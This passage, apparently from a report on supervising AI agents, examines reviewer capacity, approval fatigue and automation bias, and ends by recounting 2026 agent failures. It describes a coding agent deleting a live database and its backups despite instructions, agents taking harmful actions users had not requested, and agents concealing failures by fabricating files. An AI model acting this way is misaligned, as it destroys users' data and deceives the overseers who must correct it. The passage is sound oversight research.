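In practice, several agents often need help at once. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) extends the fan-out approach to include the time a drone spends waiting for its operator. MIT course slides on this research describe three kinds of waiting: while the operator solves the drone's problem, while she deals with other drones, and because she has not yet responded to a new situation. If each of the programmer's agents waits an extra 3 minutes per run, adding this to the interaction time gives 20 ÷ (5 + 3) + 1 = 3.5 agents instead of five.

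In Cummings and Mitchell's simulation, including waiting time reduced the predicted capacity by up to 67%. Most of the delay came from operators losing track of what was happening. Even in a highly automated system where the operator handled only exceptions, capacity fell by 36%. The refund manager could have the same problem, because she still needs time to notice and understand what has changed.

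The percentages from simulated drones do not apply to office agents. The adjusted formula also treats all the time an agent spends waiting as time when the supervisor is busy. That is reasonable while she is working out what has gone wrong, but while an agent waits in a queue, she can help another. Where delays do little harm, as with a coding agent that can sit idle over lunch, the formula probably underestimates how many agents she can supervise.

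### The queue of escalated cases

When agents run a workflow, the supervisor's load depends much more on how many cases reach her than on how many agents there are. Suppose the refund shop now handles 1,000 cases a day, the agent escalates 10% of them, and each escalated case takes the clerk 5 minutes. That is 500 minutes of work in a 480-minute day, so she falls another four cases behind every day even if she never takes a break. If the agent escalates 6%, she has 300 minutes of work and is busy for 62.5% of the day.

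At 6% she seems to have plenty of room for more cases, but waiting times grow much faster than the work does. In the simplest model of a queue with one server, the average wait before she starts on a case is

average wait = time per case × u ÷ (1 − u),

where u is the share of her time that is already taken up. The table applies this to the shop.

| Share of cases escalated | Minutes of work a day | Share of the day she is busy | Average wait |
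|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 200 | 42% | about 4 minutes |
| 6% | 300 | 62.5% | about 8 minutes |
| 8% | 400 | 83% | 25 minutes |
| 8.6% | 432 | 90% | 45 minutes |
| 9% | 450 | 94% | 75 minutes |
| 10% | 500 | 104% | grows every day |

Waits grow so sharply because cases arrive in bunches. Five claims that arrive together make 25 minutes of work. A clerk with more than a third of her day free soon catches up, but if she is busy 90% of the time, the next bunch often arrives before she has cleared the last.

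The model assumes that cases arrive independently and at random, at a steady average rate, and that the time per case varies widely around an average of 5 minutes (an exponential distribution). It also assumes that one person takes the cases in order, that no customer gives up, and that the queue has settled into its long-run pattern. Average waits would be half as long if every case took exactly 5 minutes, and much longer if, for example, a faulty batch of headphones produced 40 claims in one morning.

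Unlike the server in the model, people also do not start the next case as soon as the last one ends. Donmez, Nehme and Cummings (2010) found that busier operators of unmanned vehicles were slower to turn their attention to a waiting vehicle. Their simulation matched the experimental data more closely once they included this effect. The longest waits in the table may therefore be underestimates.

Sharing a queue shortens the wait. If two clerks took twice as many cases from one list, and each was busy 90% of the time, the average wait would fall from 45 minutes to about 21, because one clerk can take new cases while the other is stuck on a difficult one.

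A long queue can also undo an approval gate. Suppose the shop relaxed its rule and let the agent pay an escalated claim if nobody had started on it within 30 minutes. In the same one-clerk model, about 7% of claims wait longer than that when the clerk is busy 62.5% of the time, and about half do when she is busy 90% of the time. At that higher load, the agent would pay about half of the larger refunds without anybody having looked at them. Keeping the original rule, under which the agent pays nothing until the clerk decides, avoids this but leaves customers angry about the wait.

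The shop could also shorten the queue by telling the agent to escalate fewer cases, but then no person would review some of the doubtful ones unless they appeared in a sample check.

### Checking a sample

A manager can't read 1,000 refunds a day, but she can read 50 chosen at random. If she recognises every error she sees, the chance that n checks find at least one is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is again the error rate. This follows from the formula for a clean record.

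At an error rate of 1%, a manager who recognises every error she sees has about a 39% chance of finding at least one in 50 checks, and about a 95% chance in 300. If she recognises only 60% of the errors she sees, her chances fall to 26% and 84%. A misreading of the returns policy that makes 5% of refunds wrong is easier to find. If she recognises every error, she has a 92% chance of catching one in 50 checks, probably on the first day.

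Rare errors are much harder to find. Suppose one case in 10,000 sends a customer's bank details to a stranger. At 1,000 cases a day, this happens about once every ten working days. A daily random sample of 50 covers 5% of the cases, so on average 19 leaks would happen before the manager saw one. She would need to check about 30,000 cases to have a 95% chance of finding one. Random sampling is no more likely to pick a disastrous case than a trivial one, and the manager sees the error only after the harm is done. Severe errors therefore need a limit, a gate or an automatic test that covers every case. The manager can also weight her sample towards higher stakes. If only 20 of the day's refunds exceed $80, she can read all 20 and choose the other 30 cases at random.

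If one employee handles the escalated cases and also checks the sample, 50 checks at 3 minutes each add 150 minutes to her 300 minutes of escalated cases, so she is busy for 94% of the day. The checks do not have to delay any customers, because she can leave them until the queue is empty, but this also makes them the first thing she will drop on a busy day.

### Code review at a company that doubled its output

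The best field evidence on overloaded supervisors comes from software, where programmers have long reviewed each other's work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set engineers a target of using AI to double their merged pull requests (proposed code changes that become part of the company's code) within a year. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

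Developers started using AI at different times, so the researchers compared the change in each one's monthly output after starting with the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same in those months. The analysis included the 564 developers with at least three active months. The average active developer opened 44.3 pull requests in April 2026, 2.09 times the 21.2 a month of early 2025. That increase includes the effects of everything else that changed at the company, and the researchers' more cautious estimate for AI use is 1.46 times. The tools were not randomly assigned, so even this figure may partly reflect the kind of developer who used AI heavily.

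Review changed more than output did.

| Share of pull requests | Before the increase | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| A human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |

Pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1 while the number of reviewers grew by a factor of only 1.5, so the load on each reviewer roughly doubled. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved about twice as many without comment as before. Reviewers seem to have a fixed capacity for careful review and to handle the extra work with quick approvals. But some may instead have read the changes closely and had nothing to add because an AI reviewer had already caught the faults.

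Careful review also stayed slow. Before the surge, the slowest tenth of pull requests with written human comments took at least 63 hours from first commit to completion. That minimum peaked near 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. The company's overall times recovered because more pull requests skipped this kind of review.

He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden drop in quality. The share of changes that undid earlier ones did not rise. After adjusting for how busy each code author was, the researchers also found that authors were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature after an AI-written change. Neither measure would detect faults that nobody has found yet, or code that will be hard to maintain in two years. Much of the earlier review may also have been unnecessary. The study shows that the number of people checking did not keep up with the output, but it does not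 measure how much harm that did. The company also had unlimited budgets for AI tools and many new projects, so the researchers regard its productivity gain as an upper bound, not an industry average.

### From code to finished software

If human attention is the bottleneck, finished software should increase less than code does. Demirer, Musolff and Yang tested this in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026), using data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same calendar week a year earlier, and compared their output afterwards. Together, autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer and agents that work unattended increased commits (saved sets of code changes) by 180%, but projects by only 50% and releases by 30%. More new apps also appeared in the large app marketplaces, but total use of new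 apps did not rise.

Demirer and colleagues explain this with a "weak-link" model, in which each stage of production combines the output of the stage before with human effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the two. This number describes how easily one input can replace the other, and any value below 1 means that more of one is of limited use without more of the other. As an illustration, give code and human effort equal weight and measure both relative to their level before AI. The model's formula for one stage is then

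output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × effort⁻³)^(−1/3).

If the amount of code doubles and human effort stays the same, output rises by only 21%. Even unlimited code could raise output by at most 26%.

A human bottleneck could explain the measured fall from 180% to 30%, but the researchers did not time anyone's reviews. Some of the additional commits may have been experiments that nobody intended to release, and a developer can commit more often without producing more work. The data also leave out software that companies build for internal use, where many agents work.

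Two studies of open-source projects also show less review, though the pattern is less uniform. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines 224 organisations' public AI projects. Another person reviewed about 80% of pull requests without signs of AI, and the rate for those with signs of AI was lower by a median of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappears when the results are weighted by contributor, so a few very prolific people may account for it. Among contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", the review rate fell below 30%. Their rate was already about 50% in early 2024, before the researchers could detect any AI use, so AI does not explain all of the difference. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most pull requests made with AI were closed without explicit review. Those from people with little ownership of the code went through faster and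 with less scrutiny than those from core members, the opposite of the pattern for human work.

### "AI brain fry"

Supervising agents may also wear people out. Researchers from BCG and the University of California, Riverside, surveyed 1,488 full-time American workers and described what they called "AI brain fry" in Harvard Business Review. According to Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026), 14% of those who used AI said they had had mental fatigue from "excessive use of, interaction with, and/or oversight of AI tools". These workers described a buzzing feeling, difficulty focusing and slower decisions. ITPro reports that the share was 18% in software engineering and 26% in marketing, but about 9% among managers and leaders.

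*‘AI brain fry’ is real* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes a survey in which workers whose use of AI required a lot of oversight reported 14% more mental effort, 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload. People reported higher productivity when they used up to three AI tools, but much lower productivity at four or more. The survey counted tools, and one tool can run many agents, so this result doesn't show that people should supervise at most three agents. People who were already overloaded may have turned to more tools for help. The survey relies on people's own reports at one point in time, and its definition of brain fry combines using AI with overseeing it.

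The more useful finding for deciding how many agents one person can supervise is that the kind of work matters. A language model whose text had to be read and interpreted, for example, needed more oversight than an agent that completed administrative tasks. Using AI to replace repetitive tasks could reduce the strain. An hour of careful reading is therefore likely to be more tiring than an hour of routine exceptions, although both count equally in the fan-out formula. Tired supervisors also catch fewer mistakes, so a number of agents that is manageable in the morning may be too many by late afternoon.

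### Agents that review other agents

Companies already use agents to reduce this load. Suppose the refund shop adds a second agent that reads all 1,000 of the day's decisions, of which 10 are wrong. If it catches 72% of the errors and wrongly flags 2% of the correct decisions, it sends the clerk about 27 cases. Checking these at 5 minutes each takes her 135 minutes, compared with 5,000 for all 1,000. If it wrongly flags 10% of the correct decisions, she gets about 106 cases, which is more than a full day's work. The time saved depends at least as much on how many false alarms the reviewing agent raises as on how many errors it finds.

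The 72% is realistic for some code. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested reviewing agents on past pull requests that contained known bugs, without telling them there were bugs to find. On 1,000 tasks from public projects, the best agent, which used Claude Opus 5, identified the bug among its five most important comments 71.9% of the time. Five months earlier, the figure for Claude Opus 4.6 had been 47.7%. The best agent also caught 64.2% of the bugs that people had discovered only after the code was merged, so it could have added to the original human review.

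The agents performed up to 25.5% worse on 800 tasks from one large company's private code, which more often required background knowledge of the project. They also did worse on large changes and on bugs that depended on distant parts of the code, and some relied on misleading descriptions of what a change did. Supervisors would most like help with such changes. The main score counts known bugs found, so it gives little information about how many of an agent's other comments were false alarms. Yang and colleagues also cite an experiment in which reviews written by a language model helped expert developers find more minor problems but no additional serious ones, and did not save them time. The paper concludes that people are still needed in code review.

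Adding more reviewing agents helps less if they make the same mistakes. If two agents each miss 28% of errors independently, together they would miss only about 8%. But suppose both miss the same 20% of errors, and each independently catches 90% of the rest. Each agent would still catch 72% of all errors, but together they would miss nearly 21%, and adding more similar agents could not bring that below 20%. Agents built on the same model may share gaps in their training. Agents built on different models can also make the same mistake if they rely on the same incorrect order record.

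Yang and colleagues found results that fit this pattern, though they did not measure shared errors. Using several agents improved bug detection by 4.7% at 5.55 times the cost, while instructing an agent to explore the code more improved it by up to 5.8% at 1.1 times the cost. The small gain from using several agents may have other causes, such as how the agents divided the work. The researchers used AI models from three companies to judge whether a review had found the bug, partly because a model may favour work from its own family.

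The refund shop could similarly use a different model for reviewing and have it fetch the order itself, without seeing the first agent's summary. An ordinary program, which isn't prone to a language model's misunderstandings, could check that no refund exceeds the price paid. A person would still need to recheck some of the refunds the reviewing agent passed. In the example with few false alarms, about three wrong refunds remain among 973, and a random sample of 50 has a 13% chance of including any of them. That person would learn more by planting a few known errors among the day's refunds and counting how many the reviewing agent catches.

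## Why supervisors miss errors and what keeps them able to catch them

The calculations so far have used a fixed catch rate for each reviewer. In practice, a reviewer's catch rate can fall within an afternoon, and it may also fall over the years if she no longer does the work herself. Engineers and psychologists described this problem in factories and cockpits decades before there were AI agents to supervise.

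### Bainbridge's argument

The classic account is *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper about industrial plants with some examples from aircraft. It describes a designer who regards human operators as unreliable and automates as much of their work as possible. Operators are left with the tasks the designer couldn't work out how to automate, which in practice means monitoring the system and taking over when it isn't working.

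Taking over requires skill, which fades without practice. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level smoothly, with few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots in both directions. After a long period of only watching, the experienced operator may perform like the inexperienced one. Her knowledge fades too, because people recall best what they use often. People also learn how a process behaves mainly by acting on it and seeing what happens.

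An operator who takes over from automation also lacks a current picture of the plant. Bainbridge notes that manual operators came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who must respond quickly to an alarm can't do that. She takes over because something has gone wrong, so the job requires more skill than usual even though she has less.

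Experiments published in 1950 showed that after about half an hour, even highly motivated people cannot keep their visual attention on a source where very little happens. An alarm can monitor the process instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making the operator keep a log doesn't help much, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The operator also has to judge whether the machine is doing the job properly, even though the company automated the job because the machine does it better than the operator.

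Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anybody to step in, may need the greatest investment in training their operators.

Some of this applies only weakly to office work. A refund clerk has no delicate manual skill to lose, and the shop can stop all payments while she reads the file. Bainbridge recommends automatic shutdown wherever it is simple and cheap, and considers the problem much harder when a process has to keep going, as with an aircraft in flight. But the clerk's knowledge of customers, products and common frauds can fade just as an operator's knowledge of a plant does. Bainbridge also wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, and warned that a controller can hide a fault by compensating for it until the fault is out of control. Agents may be worse than older machines in this respect, because a language model's summary of a claim is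 usually just as clear when the model has misread it.

### Automation bias

Supervisors of agents are most likely to accept wrong output when they can't judge it themselves. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who used coding agents at work, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also worked. One developer had shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier. They had reviewed every line, and the lines "looked legit". Another said that with an unfamiliar code library, there was usually no choice but to trust the model. In both cases, a company's records would show a completed human review.

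A third developer gave the same prompt to two different agents and felt more confident when they agreed, although different agents can make the same error.

Even on familiar work, the developers took shortcuts when checking what an agent had done. They read the agent's plan and assumed that the agent had followed it, accepted code because it passed its tests, or skimmed a summary of the changes for anything odd. Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations to more output than anyone could read. Passing tests are good evidence if a person has made sure that the tests cover what the customer needs. Relying on the plan is riskier, because the developers complained that agents stray from their instructions.

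The developers took shortcuts only in some cases. One read and approved every line of code for a larger system, while another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, when these developers mostly delegated small tasks. The study describes how experienced developers check agents' work but does not measure how many errors they miss.

### Approval fatigue

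Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the permission prompts they see; an earlier company post put the figure at 93%. A high approval rate does not prove carelessness, since a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if 97% of them were harmless. Anthropic adds that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, so they do not approve everything by reflex. But people may reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, while a request to run one command leaves little room for preference. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make these decisions, warns against treating repeated approval as a sign of what users want, since it may only show that they are tired.

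Through a research vendor, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused the command 13.6% of the time. They caught about 17% early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode, in which a second model checks each action in place of the user, blocked 89% of the same commands.

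Approval fatigue would explain this fall, although the testers who reached 50 prompts may have differed from the others. More surprisingly, testers who had seen few prompts caught only 17% of the dangerous commands, so fatigue within the session cannot be the main reason for the misses. Testers may have brought a habit of clicking through prompts from their ordinary work. They may also have cared less because none of their own code was at risk. Anthropic sells the product that did so well in the comparison, and nobody outside the company appears to have repeated the test.

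The company also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker because users chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

Reducing the number of prompts, the obvious remedy, did not work in an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The 113 participants, none with a professional software background, supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved each action separately, another had a model review the actions, and the last set standing rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never"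 for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

| Who decided | Share of the seven excessive actions that went ahead |
|---|---|
| The participant, for each action | about 40% |
| A reviewing model | about 46% |
| The participant, through standing rules | about 60% |

The rules cut the number of prompts from 18 to about 11, yet more of the excessive actions went ahead. Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them. They explicitly approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead in this group. Fatigue is an unlikely explanation, since there were only 18 actions in the whole day. Some participants may have thought the extra actions were helpful, and they would not always have been wrong.

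Yan's reviewing model did no better than the people, whereas Anthropic's did far better. The two tests differ in many ways, but one likely reason is that Anthropic used clearly dangerous commands, while Yan used ordinary actions that nobody had asked for. Anthropic's earlier results support this explanation. On 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than its user wanted, the automatic check missed 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to.

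Supervisors can make bad approvals even when they are paying attention. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched to automatic approval. In 31, the prompt did not contain enough information for a sensible decision. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code is in that file to run. An alert expert who saw only the prompt could still approve it.

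A gate can also become less safe as it sends more cases to a person. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reaches this conclusion by modeling a reviewer who tires, but does not test it on people. Anthropic's figures can illustrate it. Suppose an agent attempts ten dangerous actions a day. One gate sends the reviewer 50 requests a day, including six of the dangerous actions, and she catches 17% of those six, or about one a day. A stricter gate sends her 500 requests a day, including all ten. If she then catches only 5% of the dangerous actions, she stops one every two days.

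### Losing track of the work

Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what a system is doing and what that means. A supervisor can be alert and sceptical and still lack it. Suppose the refund manager sees that refunds for one model of headphones have tripled. The batch may be faulty, the agent may have misread a new policy, or fraudsters may have discovered the $100 limit. A clerk who had handled the claims herself would probably know the cause, because she would have read the same complaint about a cracked hinge all day. The manager has to open the files to find out, while the agent keeps paying refunds.

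The developers in the study by Dhanorkar and colleagues rarely watched their agents at work, and most looked at an agent's reasoning only when something prompted them to. They noticed trouble through indirect signs, such as a run that took unusually long. Two said that correcting an agent partway through a task was inefficient or unreliable, and one of them preferred to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again. Restarting was practical because their tasks were short, but it would waste much more time on a task that takes an agent six hours.

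Supervisors can also lose track of an agent's work gradually. One developer wanted to change something like a font size in code that an agent had written, and spent "quite a bit of time" working out how the code was organised. *Hedwig* (2026) reports a survey of 21 experienced users of coding agents, in which 12 worried about losing their understanding of their own codebase and 13 about subtle bugs that pass review. These worries are connected, because a reviewer who no longer knows how the parts of the code fit together is less likely to notice a bug that depends on two of them.

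### Whether skills fade

The most direct recent evidence on skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel for growths that could become cancer. Detection software marks suspicious spots on the screen during the search. Researchers can then measure how well the same doctors do without it.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues at four Polish centres. The study compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after their centres introduced it. The share in which they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

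A later Norwegian trial did not find such a fall. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 procedures, before they had the software, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. It counted procedures in which doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, so its percentages are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

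| Doctors | Without AI, before using it | With AI | Without AI, after using it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | not compared | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither study had a control group of doctors who never used the software. In Poland, the mix of patients may have changed between the two periods. In Norway, the less experienced doctors kept learning over roughly two years, which could have hidden a loss of skill. Three of them also performed 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase. The group's apparent improvement from 31.9% to 36.3% almost disappears once the analysis accounts for who did the procedures. For the experienced doctors, the Norwegian results are compatible with no change or a moderate decline. The software had not improved their detection, so they may never have come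 to depend on it.

The two studies make skill loss plausible but far from established, and they concern a milder form of automation than agents. The doctors still held the instrument and examined the bowel themselves throughout, while the software only pointed out areas to check. Bainbridge's argument would predict a larger loss when somebody hands a whole task to an agent, because they stop practising it, but neither study can show whether that happens.

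### "Oversight degrades the overseer"

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, extend Bainbridge's argument to agents. They claim that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that supervising an agent weakens the attention, judgement and knowledge that supervision needs. In their account, a user has to pursue her own goal while checking the agent's steps, and the agent produces more material than she can follow. She falls back on quick judgements, gets less practice at careful ones and becomes worse at them.

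The most original part of the paper is its account of a feedback loop. Developers often train models on people's reactions and evaluate agents partly by whether users approve of their actions. Suppose tired clerks approve refunds faster when the agent's summary is short and confident. If the developer counts those approvals as successes, training will favour such summaries. The next clerk then has even less reason to open the file, and her approvals reinforce the pattern. This can happen without anyone intending it, whenever the developer rewards approval and approval no longer means that somebody checked.

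Mitchell and colleagues call the loop "potential" and report no experiment on it. They cite separate evidence for some of its links, including research in which users preferred and trusted models that agreed with them too readily, and research in which agents concealed their failures, sometimes by fabricating files. Demonstrating the whole loop would require showing that approvals from inattentive reviewers entered a model's training, that the model's output changed as a result, and that later reviewers caught fewer errors.

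The evidence also doesn't fully support the slogan. Much of the research behind it is about people who use AI to do a task, such as writing an essay, rather than people who supervise an agent. The best test would measure supervisors' ability to find errors before and after several months of overseeing agents, and compare them with a similar group who did the work by hand. The paper's strongest argument is that designers should find out whether overseeing agents affects this ability, and that they currently measure an agent's speed and accuracy much more carefully than its supervisor's.

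Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine only returns results for the user to judge, while an agent asks the user to authorise actions in a plan that is still unfolding. They also doubt that people can adapt as quickly as agents change. The higher interruption rate among experienced Claude Code users is some evidence of adaptation, but it does not show how many mistakes those users still miss.

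Better tools can catch many errors, but they don't solve the whole problem. Anthropic's automatic check blocked 89% of the planted commands. Mitchell and colleagues agree that tools are necessary, but point out that an explanation can itself be wrong and can increase trust that the agent hasn't earned. Better interfaces also can't give a reviewer knowledge of the work that she never had. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to running systems themselves. Someone who leaves every routine decision to the automatic check will come to these reviews with little recent practice, which is the problem Bainbridge described.

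Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that better-aligned models will make oversight unnecessary. One of their answers is that developers increasingly train models on feedback from other models, which makes human feedback less useful for correcting them. If so, the feedback loop they describe is also weaker, because careless human approvals matter less when they make up a smaller part of training.

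### Countermeasures

Mitchell and colleagues list more than 20 measures that could keep supervisors effective. Most come from other fields, and there is little evidence from AI agents for even the most promising ones.

| Measure | Problem it addresses | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Recording one's own view first | Automation bias | Borrowed from research on AI advice |
| Batch review | Approval fatigue | Indirect evidence from coding agents |
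| Planted errors | Inattention that nobody has noticed | Tested with agents, but only as a measurement |
| Breaks and rotation | Tiredness | Borrowed from research on vigilance and shift work |
| Regular unaided work | Loss of skill and knowledge | Borrowed from industrial plants |
| Separating the reviewer from whoever gains | A motive to approve | Borrowed from the design of organisations |

The refund clerk can read the claim and enter an amount before the software shows her the agent's. She must work from the original documents, not the agent's summary. The agent's figure then can't influence hers, and the shop gets a record of how often they disagree. This takes nearly as long as doing the work without an agent, so it is practical only for large claims and a small sample of the rest. Mitchell and colleagues mention early evidence that people dislike systems that reduce their reliance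 on AI, so a company may have to require this step.

In batch review, the agent finishes a logical unit of work and presents all of it at once. The reviewer can then see how the changes fit together instead of judging commands one by one. People rejected 39% of plans and 3% of individual requests, which suggests that they engage more with larger units, though this was not a test of batch review. More than half of the 21 users in the *Hedwig* survey preferred check-ins at key milestones. Payments and deletions still need separate approval, as they do when people approve whole plans. A large batch can also overwhelm the reviewer. Some developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues felt they had to reread everything each time the agent fixed one fault.

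A company can measure the catch rate, d in the earlier formula, directly by planting errors. Anthropic's test shows that this can be done safely with agents, because the test changed only the wording of the prompt and approving it ran nothing dangerous. But small samples give only rough estimates. If a clerk catches 5 of 20 planted errors, her true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 49%, so a company would have to combine results over several months or several reviewers.

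It is less clear that planted errors keep reviewers attentive. Bainbridge warned against raising a machine's failure rate to hold the operator's attention, because the operator would stop trusting the machine. She cited a study in which computer assistance worsened performance because operators still made every decision themselves and also had to check the computer. A company can reduce the risk of distrust by telling reviewers that it plants errors and revealing each one immediately afterwards. Mitchell and colleagues add that monitoring reviewers this way is a form of workplace surveillance. If a missed error counts against a reviewer in her annual appraisal, she may start rejecting anything slightly unusual.

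The evidence for breaks and rotation is the half-hour limit in the vigilance experiments and the decline in the testers' performance after 50 prompts, though Anthropic did not test whether a break would have restored it. By Bainbridge's argument, frequent rotation also has a drawback, because each new supervisor needs time to learn what the agents have been doing. Rotating supervisors between tasks with the same agents might preserve more of that knowledge than rotating them between unrelated teams.

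Regular unaided work is the most direct response to fading skill. Bainbridge suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that was impractical. In the refund shop, each clerk could settle 20 claims a week from the original documents, without seeing the agent's version until afterwards. This would also independently check the agent's decisions on those claims. Nobody knows how much practice is enough. The Polish doctors still performed 648 colonoscopies without AI in the three months after the software arrived, and their detection rate fell anyway. If the software did cause the decline, occasional unaided work may not be enough to protect skill.

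With most agents, the user is also the supervisor, so she has a motive to approve the agent's work. A programmer who wants to finish a feature by Friday, for example, is a poor judge of whether her agent's code is ready. A company can address this by giving the review to a colleague, as long as it doesn't judge that colleague by how many approvals she gets through.

Motivation can suffer even without a conflict of interest. For *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked four groups of experts in psychology and computer science to oversee an AI system that graded student tests. Each participant had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds for each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to concentrate on borderline grades or on the kinds of answer the AI tended to misjudge. They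 also wanted to know exactly what they were responsible for, understand how the system reached its grades, contribute something of their own and discuss cases with other overseers. These were design workshops and didn't test whether meeting these preferences would help participants catch more errors.

### How juniors gain judgement

Most of today's supervisors learned the work before agents took it over. Bainbridge saw the same situation in 1983, when former manual operators were monitoring the new automatic plants. She worried that these systems relied on skills that later generations of operators could not be expected to have. In the refund shop, the manager knows what a suspicious claim looks like because she once handled thousands of ordinary ones. A trainee who receives only the escalated claims never builds that knowledge and may not realise what she is missing.

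The colonoscopy studies had mixed results. In Norway, the less experienced doctors found more polyps with the software, but the advantage did not clearly last once they had to work without it, as the researchers had expected it would. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that training with such software improved trainees' later colonoscopies, but their retrospective study covered only six doctors. Such software may suit learning unusually well because it points out a polyp while the trainee is looking at the same image. A trainee can't learn from a claim that an agent settles overnight unless somebody shows her the case.

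Bainbridge doubted that classroom teaching could replace practice, since people understand and remember little of what they have never had to use. Trainees therefore need to work on a number of real cases early. A new clerk might spend her first months deciding claims herself, with the agent's decision hidden until she has entered her own. When the two disagree, an experienced colleague would explain which was right, because otherwise she may learn to copy the agent. Later she could review the agent's work with planted errors among the cases, and practise on past failures that only her trainer knows about. Bainbridge recommended the same kind of exercise for rare faults in industrial plants. Nobody can rehearse a fault that has never occurred, so the aim was to teach general ways of investigating a problem.

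All of this costs money, because the agent could have settled the trainee's claims faster. The shop would see little benefit in the first year. Most of it would come when the current manager leaves and someone else has to decide whether the agent is wrong.

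## What the agent failures of 2026 showed about supervision

Tests with planted errors show how often people miss mistakes, while failures in real use also show whether anybody was watching, how long the agent carried on and who had the power to stop it. Four cases from 2026 are documented in enough detail to compare on these points. One happened at a small software company, and the other three involved agents that OpenAI was testing, training or using internally. Much of the record comes from the companies involved, which had reasons to present their own role favourably.

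### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings, customers and payments. On 24 April 2026 (the date in the AI Incident Database), its coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a staging environment, where companies test changes before they go live. The agent hit a credential problem and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume, which turned out to hold the live database. The company's founder, Jer Crane, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the deletion took nine seconds.

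The main safeguards were written instructions from Cursor and PocketOS that the agent should not do anything destructive unless the user asked. Nobody had to approve the deletion, and the hosting company, Railway, carried it out without asking for confirmation. The agent used a credential that PocketOS had created for a minor administrative purpose, and Crane did not know that it could also be used to delete live data. Railway kept the backups in the same volume as the data, so the agent deleted those too.

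Crane noticed almost immediately and contacted Railway's chief executive within 10 minutes, but the deletion had already finished. The next day, a Saturday, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails, and restored the system from a three-month-old backup. Railway later recovered the database. Abdelwahab reports on Railway's blog that PocketOS has all its data back, so the lasting harm was the disruption rather than the loss of records.

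Tom's Hardware reports that Railway also now gives customers 48 hours to undo a volume deletion requested by a program, as it already did for deletions made by hand on its website. Railway's staff had known about the difference. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum, a customer asked for help with a volume deleted on 13 April, 11 days before the PocketOS case, and an employee replied that this kind of deletion was immediate and permanent.

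When Crane asked the agent to explain itself, it listed the rules it had broken, which he calls a confession. An agent's stated reasons are weak evidence of why it acted. But Crane's broader argument is that the systems an agent connects to must enforce its limits, and that doesn't depend on the agent's explanation. He puts most of the blame on Cursor and Railway, though PocketOS had also left a powerful credential within the agent's reach and had no recent backup stored elsewhere.

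### A long-running model that OpenAI withdrew and restored

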